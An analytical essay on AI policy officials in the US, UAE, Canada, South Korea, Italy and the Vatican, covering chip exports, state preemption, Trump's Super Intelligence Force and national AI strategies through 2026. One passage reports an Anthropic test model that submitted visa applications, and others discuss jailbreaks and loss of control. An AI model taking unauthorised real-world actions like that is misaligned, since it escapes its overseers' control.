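Trump named David Sacks his AI and crypto czar in December 2024. Sacks was an early PayPal executive, ran the investment firm Craft Ventures, and had raised money for Trump's campaign. He served as a special government employee, which let him keep his firm.

Sacks probably had the most influence on chip exports. In its last days, the Biden administration had issued a rule capping the number of advanced AI chips that most countries could buy. Sacks argued that the caps would push friendly countries towards Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, and the Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. That month he helped negotiate an agreement that could give the United Arab Emirates hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's best chips a year.

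Sacks made a similar argument for selling chips to China itself. If Chinese companies could buy good but not the best American chips, he reasoned, they would stay dependent on American technology, and Huawei would have fewer customers to fund its research. Opponents in both parties replied that a shortage of computing power was the main constraint on Chinese AI, and that China would buy the chips and still develop its own. Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in the summer of 2025 and of the much more powerful H200 in December. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied Trump in person for these sales, so it is hard to say how much Sacks influenced the decisions.

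Sacks also wanted to stop states from regulating AI. He argued that a startup could not comply with 50 different sets of rules, and that Democratic states would use theirs to push political views into models. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, and a second attempt at a ban failed that autumn. In December, with Sacks beside him, Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also threatened to withhold some of those states' broadband money, and asked Sacks and Kratsios to draft a federal law to replace the state laws. An order cannot cancel a state law. By October 2026 Congress had still passed no broad AI law, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

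Much of this came from his view that the "doomers" had been wrong. In August 2025 he wrote that they had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become godlike. Instead, several companies had models of about the same quality and kept overtaking each other. He thought competition would keep any one of them from gaining too much power. Two months later he accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would hurt smaller rivals.

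Sacks had a point about concentration of power, at least in the short term. But close competition is not evidence that people can control the models, and it gives companies a reason to hurry. His argument also depends on AI self-improvement staying slow. By November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was telling the prime minister that companies were already using AI to speed up development of their next models.

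The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. He called the story a "nothing burger". His representatives said he had followed the ethics rules, sold large holdings, and lost money by serving. His disclosures listed most of the 449 as ordinary software or hardware businesses, even though they advertised themselves as AI companies, so few would have gained from any one decision.

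The White House had also given Sacks ethics waivers, on the grounds that his remaining stakes were too small a part of his wealth to affect his judgement. The waivers let him take part in decisions that could affect his investments, whereas Matt Clifford had accepted conditions in London that kept him out of certain decisions. Nobody has shown that Sacks changed a policy to help a company he owned, but the public had to rely on the White House's assurance that he would not.

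Sacks left the post in March 2026 after using up the 130 days allowed to a special government employee, and now co-chairs PCAST with Kratsios. The council is only advisory, but his opinions still make news. In September, after Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned about AI, Sacks wrote that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. NPR took this as support for the warnings and for a slowdown.

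That reading is doubtful. The line is more naturally read as a taunt that companies that really want to slow down can do so tomorrow, without asking the government to slow everyone. This fits what he had said about Anthropic a year before. A few weeks after the remark, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) still listed him among those wary of both a slowdown and new regulation. Altman and Amodei could fairly reply that a company that stops alone mostly gives its competitors the lead, which is why they might want a common rule.

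### Krishnan, Ball and the AI Action Plan

Trump's order of 23 January 2025 gave Kratsios, Sacks and the national security adviser 180 days to write an AI plan. Two less senior advisers did much of the work. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was senior policy adviser on AI. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who wrote a newsletter on AI, joined OSTP in April and became the plan's main staff drafter. The public submitted more than 10,000 comments.

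The White House published the plan on 23 July, with more than 90 recommended actions. Officials were to speed up permits for data centres, encourage open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and promote American AI exports. They were to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to give it certain federal funds, and to buy language models only from developers whose systems were free of "top-down ideological bias". Trump signed three orders that day to carry out the parts on permits, exports and bias.

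The plan also addressed some dangers more seriously than Trump's speeches had. It recommended research into how models work and how to control them, tests of frontier models for cyber and biological risks, and DNA screening at institutions that receive federal research money. Trump had campaigned on removing rules and building quickly, so he would have wanted much of the plan no matter who drafted it. He had not campaigned on the safety measures, so they are the part most likely to reflect his advisers' own influence.

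Krishnan talked about risk mainly as the risk of losing customers. He measured success in the AI race by market share, meaning how much of the world's AI work ran on American chips and models. This is a useful measure of commercial strength, but it is little help in judging whether anyone is using the systems safely. He announced in June 2026 that he was leaving.

Ball left in August 2025, three weeks after the plan came out, and joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He expects AI to transform society and takes the biological risk seriously, but thinks detailed regulation now would mostly lock in mistakes. He would rather have one federal standard that requires the largest developers to disclose their safety practices, with private bodies checking them.

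He has also become a critic of the government he served. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Ball called this an attempt to destroy a private company for refusing a contract term. His main fear about AI regulation was that officials would abuse it, and the Pentagon's action was a good example of such abuse, though it didn't rely on any AI regulation.

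### Susie Wiles

After Sacks left, nobody held the title of AI czar for about six months. The work went to Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, whom The Information called the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler". The publication put her time in that role at eight months, from roughly when Sacks stepped down until she lost her job in November.

Wiles was no specialist in AI, but a chief of staff decides what reaches the president and can make departments respond. Curi reported that Wiles and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews of new models. By October the department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who had led its dispute with Anthropic, were on the other side. For most of 2026, then, Wiles was moving policy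 towards more scrutiny without holding an AI title, against the advice of Sacks, the former AI czar.

### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced on 4 October 2026 that Jay Clayton would be AI czar and lead a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). Clayton, a lawyer, had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and served as the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He had been director of national intelligence only since August.

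The other leaders are Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and used to work in Silicon Valley. Vice-President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), so Clayton leads a group that includes people who outrank him. Congress has given the force no authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It was to report to Trump and Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune.

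The task force is to report on risks and opportunities and work out what the federal government should be responsible for. Clayton has already told the Wall Street Journal that it would also prevent overregulation that stifles innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Kupor told Curi that fixed rules could quickly go out of date and have unintended effects. He suggested that the task force might divide regulation among existing agencies.

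For now the administration relies on AI companies to police themselves. In late September several AI chief executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for internal and external reviews of their work. Trump called it "morally binding". Kupor and other officials think outside audits reported directly to a company's board could work about as well as government oversight, because of the consequences under securities law. The argument has some merit, since directors who ignore a written warning can face lawsuits. But securities law protects investors, and a model that is profitable for them can still endanger the public.

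The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the 120 days. Gold reported that it commissioned a report from PCAST on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last subject could include loss of control. However, Sacks and Kratsios chair PCAST, so two of the administration's firmest opponents of regulation will oversee its advice on these risks.

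Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that new laws and rules did not come up at the meeting. But the force's leaders warned AI companies that week that late reporting of incidents "will not be tolerated". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for companies to give the government early notice of break-ins, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Without a law behind it, the warning depends on other pressure the government can put on companies, such as refusing to buy from them.

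Clayton has said less about the dangers than about who should lead. In a September CNBC interview quoted by NPR, he called superintelligence a "national security issue" and rejected calls for a pause, arguing that other countries would keep going. He said no American should think that was a good strategy. This is a strong objection to the United States pausing alone, but a weaker one to a pause that China also accepted and inspectors could check, which is what many supporters of a pause want.

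In November he talked more about misuse. After outages hit air traffic, email and a classified government network, he told Congress that they seemed to come from unrelated technical faults. A few days later he said on television that AI was giving malicious people more powerful tools and that critical infrastructure would need upgrading, according to *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026).

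By then Trump's senior staff had changed. He replaced Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff on 6 November, days after Republicans lost control of Congress, according to LAist's *Trump replaces Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff* (2026). Two weeks later Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also lost his post. He and Clayton were supposed to run a working group on the company accord. Miller had reportedly pushed for Cairncross's removal because he lacked the credentials, according to Matishak's *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (2026).

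The Information described what followed as a "void" on AI and cyber policy. Part of it was in cyber policy, where Cairncross's departure left a vacancy. But Clayton had already been czar for a month when Wiles left, and the void should have been much smaller if Wiles's power had come with the title. The authority on AI seems to have belonged to Wiles and left with her.

Clayton has gained power since then, mostly through other jobs. On 22 November Axios learned that he would also be acting national cyber director until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. He will temporarily run an office that Congress created, with its own staff, in addition to the intelligence agencies. Sacks had no such office and no agencies to run, but he got a good deal done because Trump listened to him. The force's report is due around 12 February 2027, when Miller will be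 in Wiles's old job and Democrats will control both houses of Congress.

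## Ministers and advisers in the UAE, Canada, South Korea, Italy and the Vatican

Jay Clayton got most of his power over AI from his other jobs, whereas a minister has some power from the first day. In a parliamentary system such as Canada's, a minister can bring bills to cabinet, sign funding agreements and issue rules where a law allows it, and must answer for these actions in parliament. An adviser has to persuade someone else to do these things, and legislators may be unable to make the adviser explain the advice. But the title of minister does not guarantee much power. The United Arab Emirates' AI minister, for example, does not run the country's main AI companies.

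### Omar Al Olama

Omar Al Olama was 27 when Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, appointed him minister of state for artificial intelligence in October 2017. His remit grew in 2020 to include the digital economy and remote work. He promotes the national AI strategy, which runs to 2031, and encourages government departments to use AI. Ministers of state in the UAE generally have no ministry of their own, so other departments do much of this work. The Federal National Council, an advisory parliament, can question him but cannot remove him.

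The largest AI investments come from Abu Dhabi, where Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs the AI company G42 and the state-backed investment firm MGX. Tahnoon went to Washington in March 2025 to press for American chips, two months before the agreement David Sacks helped negotiate. Al Olama represents the country on AI abroad, but he has no formal authority over what G42 builds or MGX buys.

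In June 2026 the UAE's prime minister announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data to lead national strategy on AI, data governance and digital government, according to *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (Ata, 2026). The country had appointed its AI minister more than eight years earlier.

Al Olama would rather regulate particular uses of AI than the technology itself, and he often cites the history of the printing press to explain why. He argues that Ottoman rulers restricted it for centuries and that the Middle East fell behind as a result, though historians disagree about how strict any ban was. The UAE's 2024 AI charter follows his approach, listing principles but setting no penalties.

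He kept to this position in October 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies had warned that AI could outgrow human control. He said the UAE would not slow down and called its position balanced, according to Al Bayan's *عمر العلماء* (2026). A few days later he said that AI must earn trust through risk-based oversight and accountability before it gets broader decision-making powers (Ibrahim (2026), in *Omar Al Olama*). He also described a "control tower" for tracking the decisions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, according to Sky News Arabia's *الإمارات تكشف لأول مرة عن "برج مراقبة الوكلاء" لمتابعة قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

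These statements are consistent if the main danger comes from systems already in use, since a government can let development continue and still limit what each system may do. They are less convincing about loss of control, which could begin inside a laboratory before any government can monitor the model. The UAE also has a stake in such laboratories through MGX's investments in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

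Al Olama has been more willing to ask for international rules on weapons. He wants the major powers to agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems, according to Christou (2026), in *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms*. Salesforce, an American software company, lost both its UAE data centres on the first day of a war. Al Olama now calls such buildings "more important than bridges" and says the country will stop advertising where they are (Stan (2026), in *UAE minister*).

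Al Olama served on the UN advisory body that in 2024 recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Michael Kratsios later attacked this kind of arrangement. When governments met for the dialogue in July 2026, Al Olama told them that "tyrannical AI" was avoidable and that access to technology and infrastructure should have priority (Combs, 2026, *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*).

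### Evan Solomon

Mark Carney made Evan Solomon Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, two weeks after Solomon, a former political broadcaster, won a seat in Parliament. Solomon has no department of his own and works through the industry department. He is also responsible for the federal development agency for southern Ontario, which gives companies loans and grants. The 2025 budget set aside C$925.6 million over five years for public AI computing. Opposition MPs can question him in the House of Commons.

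In his first speech as minister, in June 2025, Solomon said Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation, and that he would focus on the economic benefits of AI. The previous government's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have put legal duties on the developers of "high-impact" systems, had lapsed that January when Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament. Solomon said he would not bring it back whole and would look first at privacy and data.

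He had an economic case for this. Canadian researchers did much of the early work on modern AI, but Canadian businesses have been slow to use it, and strict rules might send companies to the United States. Critics replied that people would be slow to adopt a technology they did not trust. In September 2025 he gave a task force and the public 30 days to advise him on a new national strategy. Human-rights groups and academics complained that this was too short and that the task force leaned towards industry.

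The strategy came out on 4 June 2026, after months of delay. Stephanie Ha's *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (2026) reported that it promised thousands of jobs, more use of AI and less dependence on foreign technology, but lacked details on safety. Conservatives and independent experts called the 50-page document "very short on details", and Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) listed what it left out. Vagueness is harder to excuse in a minister like Solomon, who was announcing what his own government would do, than in an adviser like Matt Clifford, who could only make recommendations to the British government.

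Solomon defended the emphasis on adoption that summer in an interview with Nichols (2026), in *Q&A*. He called AI a foundational technology and said Canada needed sovereign digital alternatives, meaning services that do not depend on foreign companies. If most industries come to rely on AI, a country that buys all of it abroad could lose access in a trade dispute. That is a good reason to have Canadian suppliers, but it does not make their products safer.

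Solomon's tone on safety changed during 2026. In February, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the public learned that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police. Solomon summoned the company's safety staff to Ottawa. In September he said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). By November he was expressing concern about frontier AI and saying that "our number one priority is Canadian safety" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*).

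A year and a half earlier, Solomon had thought Canada was paying too much attention to warnings. His change of view is clearer in his speeches than in the strategy. "Advocating" is also a modest word for a minister, because he can bring a bill to cabinet, while an envoy can do little more than advocate.

### Ha Jung-woo and sovereign AI

President Lee Jae-myung created the post of senior presidential secretary for AI in June 2025 and gave it to Ha Jung-woo, who ran AI research at Naver, South Korea's largest internet company. A senior secretary has the rank of a vice-minister and can be appointed without a vote in the National Assembly. Ha reported to the president's chief of staff for policy and handled investment and policy for AI infrastructure, according to The Korea Times (2025). The science ministry signed the contracts and ran the programmes.

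Ha had spent nine years in Naver's AI division and led the development of its Korean language model. He was a well-known advocate of "sovereign AI", a country's ability to build and run its own AI. He wanted the government to obtain advanced chips and provide them to Korean companies, which would release their models openly so that others could build on them. A week before his appointment, he proposed that South Korea lead a coalition of middle powers worried about depending on foreign technology.

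The government has followed much of this plan. According to the OECD, it is spending about 1.46 trillion won ($1.1 billion) on 13,000 advanced chips, which Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao operate. But the money came from a May 2025 supplementary budget, before Lee took office, so Ha cannot take credit for the funding.

The science ministry also runs a competition to build a national AI model. It began with five teams, and the ministry planned to drop one about every six months until two remained at the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, put the government's budget for the competition at about $350 million and called this a "rounding error" compared with what American laboratories spend. Renting 1,000 chips for one team cost 31 billion won in the second half of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*.

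Ha's old employer, Naver Cloud, was one of the five teams, which gave him a potential conflict of interest, but the ministry eliminated it in January 2026. Officials said it had failed the "sovereignty" requirements because of the weights in its encoder, the part of a model that converts images or other input into numbers (Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026)). LG AI Research, which the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, used to run, came first in the same round. That does not show favouritism, but Bae was closer to the decision than Ha because his ministry does the judging.

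#### Leaving for an election and coming back

On 27 April 2026 Ha attended the president's meeting with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The next day Lee accepted Ha's resignation so that he could run for parliament in Busan (Asia Business Daily, *President Lee Accepts Resignations of Jung Woo Ha and Eunsoo Jeon*, 2026). One ruling-party official called the decision "out of the blue" and complained that it came just when AI policy needed to move faster (Yi, *Korea's top AI official set for parliament run*, 2026). Ha lost in June with 41.26 percent of the vote to the winner's 42.96 percent, according to Herald Business.

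His post stayed empty for four months. The vice-chair of the president's AI council had also left to run for office, which left much of the coordination to the science ministry. The model competition had a ministry and a budget behind it, and it continued without them. On 18 August the ministry chose Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research for the next stage, but it was also considering a major restructuring because Korean models were still far behind the best foreign ones (Money Today (2026)).

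President Lee filled both vacancies on 30 August. Lee Hae-min, a former Google employee and a lawmaker from another party, became senior secretary. Ha became standing vice-chair of the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which the president chairs. Ha now has a minister's rank but still does not run a ministry. He held the post when he met American companies in Seoul on 25 November, according to Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *AMCHAM, AI policy chief discuss ways to deepen US-Korea cooperation*.

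The secretary is to coordinate ministries, the council to work on longer-term strategy, and the science ministry to carry out the programmes. People in the industry worry that all three could review the same projects, according to *李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대* (장, 2026). The new secretary also has to cover biotechnology, climate technology and energy.

#### Ha on safety and the AI Basic Act

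Ha returned with a new argument for sovereign AI. The United States had put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, and he warned that such controls could come back at any time. He also said the council should check whether the national model project was still viable (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

On 1 October his council held a seminar on whether to slow AI development, prompted by the company heads' warnings in September. Ha accepted that the risks were growing and that South Korea needed safeguards and ways to evaluate models, but he was wary of slowing Korean development. According to *하정우 부위원장 "AI 속도 늦추기보다 개발·평가 역량 함께 키워야"* (김, 2026), he argued that a country needs to be able to build advanced AI before others will listen to it on safety. He ranked South Korea about third in the world in its ability to develop frontier AI.

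A government needs technical experts to judge a model, but that does not mean it needs a national champion. Britain's AI Security Institute has some influence over how governments think about frontier models, although it does not build any. Third place may also be far behind the first two, as the ministry implied in its August complaint.

Kim Sung-hoon, who heads Upstage, went further than Ha at the seminar. He said South Korea should acquire AI that can improve itself before it considers slowing down (서, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"...'속도조절'은 후순위*). Upstage is one of the three companies still in the government's competition. Kim's proposal would also delay safeguards until after South Korea has the capability that worries safety researchers most.

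South Korea has a law on these risks, the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024 and which took effect in January 2026. It requires safety measures for high-performance systems and puts separate duties on "high-impact" ones (Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). A system can fall into both groups. The government promised at least a year without fines, after which the maximum fine will be 30 million won, or about $22,500, according to the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

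Before he joined the government, Ha called for a basic law that the country would build up step by step. A few weeks later, in August 2024, he recommended passing narrower laws to promote the industry and educate users before trying to pass a comprehensive one (Yoo (2024), in *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says*). The Assembly chose the broad law instead. Choi Dae-seon, who directs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, told the October seminar that the law's categories were already too narrow for frontier AI, whose abilities are general and hard to predict.

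### Paolo Benanti

Paolo Benanti has advised a pope and a prime minister, with no authority to sign or spend anything on behalf of either. He studied engineering in Rome before becoming a Franciscan friar, then wrote a doctorate on the ethics of merging people with machines. He teaches moral theology at the Pontifical Gregorian University. Few of the Vatican's many theologians could talk to engineers in technical terms. By the late 2010s, its Pontifical Academy for Life, which had mostly dealt with medical ethics, was taking an interest in AI.

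Benanti's best-known idea is "algorethics", a word he made from "algorithm" and "ethics". He wants developers to express moral limits in a form a computer can process. He also wants machines to estimate how certain it is that an action respects human dignity, and to hand the decision to a person when that certainty is low. For example, a program that ranks patients for treatment would refer a case unlike those in its training data to a doctor.

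This is more practical than a list of virtues, but it depends on the machine detecting its own uncertainty, because a system that is confident and wrong will not request help. People also have to agree on what counts as a violation of dignity, which is both a political and a technical question.

The idea was central to the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Academy, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and the Italian government signed in February 2020. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in 2023 and representatives of several Asian religions in 2024. The Call brought together groups that rarely sign the same document, but it has no inspectors or penalties, so a company can sign it without changing its practices.

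Pope Francis adopted both the idea and the word "algorethics". He used the word when the Academy launched the Call and again in June 2024, when he became the first pope to address a G7 summit, at Giorgia Meloni's invitation. Leaders rarely use an adviser's own term in their speeches, though Francis was already worried about technology and inequality before he took up AI.

In 2023 the Italian government set up a commission to study how AI would affect journalism and publishing, with Giuliano Amato, a former prime minister of the left, as its chair. Amato resigned after Meloni said publicly that she had not chosen him, and Benanti replaced him in January 2024. The commission belongs to the prime minister's office, but an undersecretary, Alberto Barachini, is the member of government responsible for the subject. Benanti could study copyright, disinformation and journalists' jobs, and make recommendations.

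Italy passed a national AI law in September 2025 that covers copyright and makes harmful deepfakes a crime. Both subjects were close to the commission's work. But many other people were pressing for action on them, and the EU had just passed its own AI Act, so the overlap is only weak evidence of Benanti's influence.

His position under Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, is less clear. The Vatican does not appear to have formally appointed him as Leo's AI adviser, and he may never have had a formal post under Francis, whom he advised informally. Leo has made AI a central subject. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, came out on 25 May 2026, and he presented it in person with the theologian Anna Rowlands (America Magazine's *Anna Rowlands on the ‘Magnifica Humanitas’ debates* (2026)) and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic.

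Leo has gone further than the Rome Call, which asked companies for promises. In the encyclical he called for strong regulation and a slowdown in AI development, according to Winfield's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*. In September, after Donald Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a hoax, Leo told reporters that he was not in "panic mode" but that leaders should take experts' warnings about catastrophic risks seriously.
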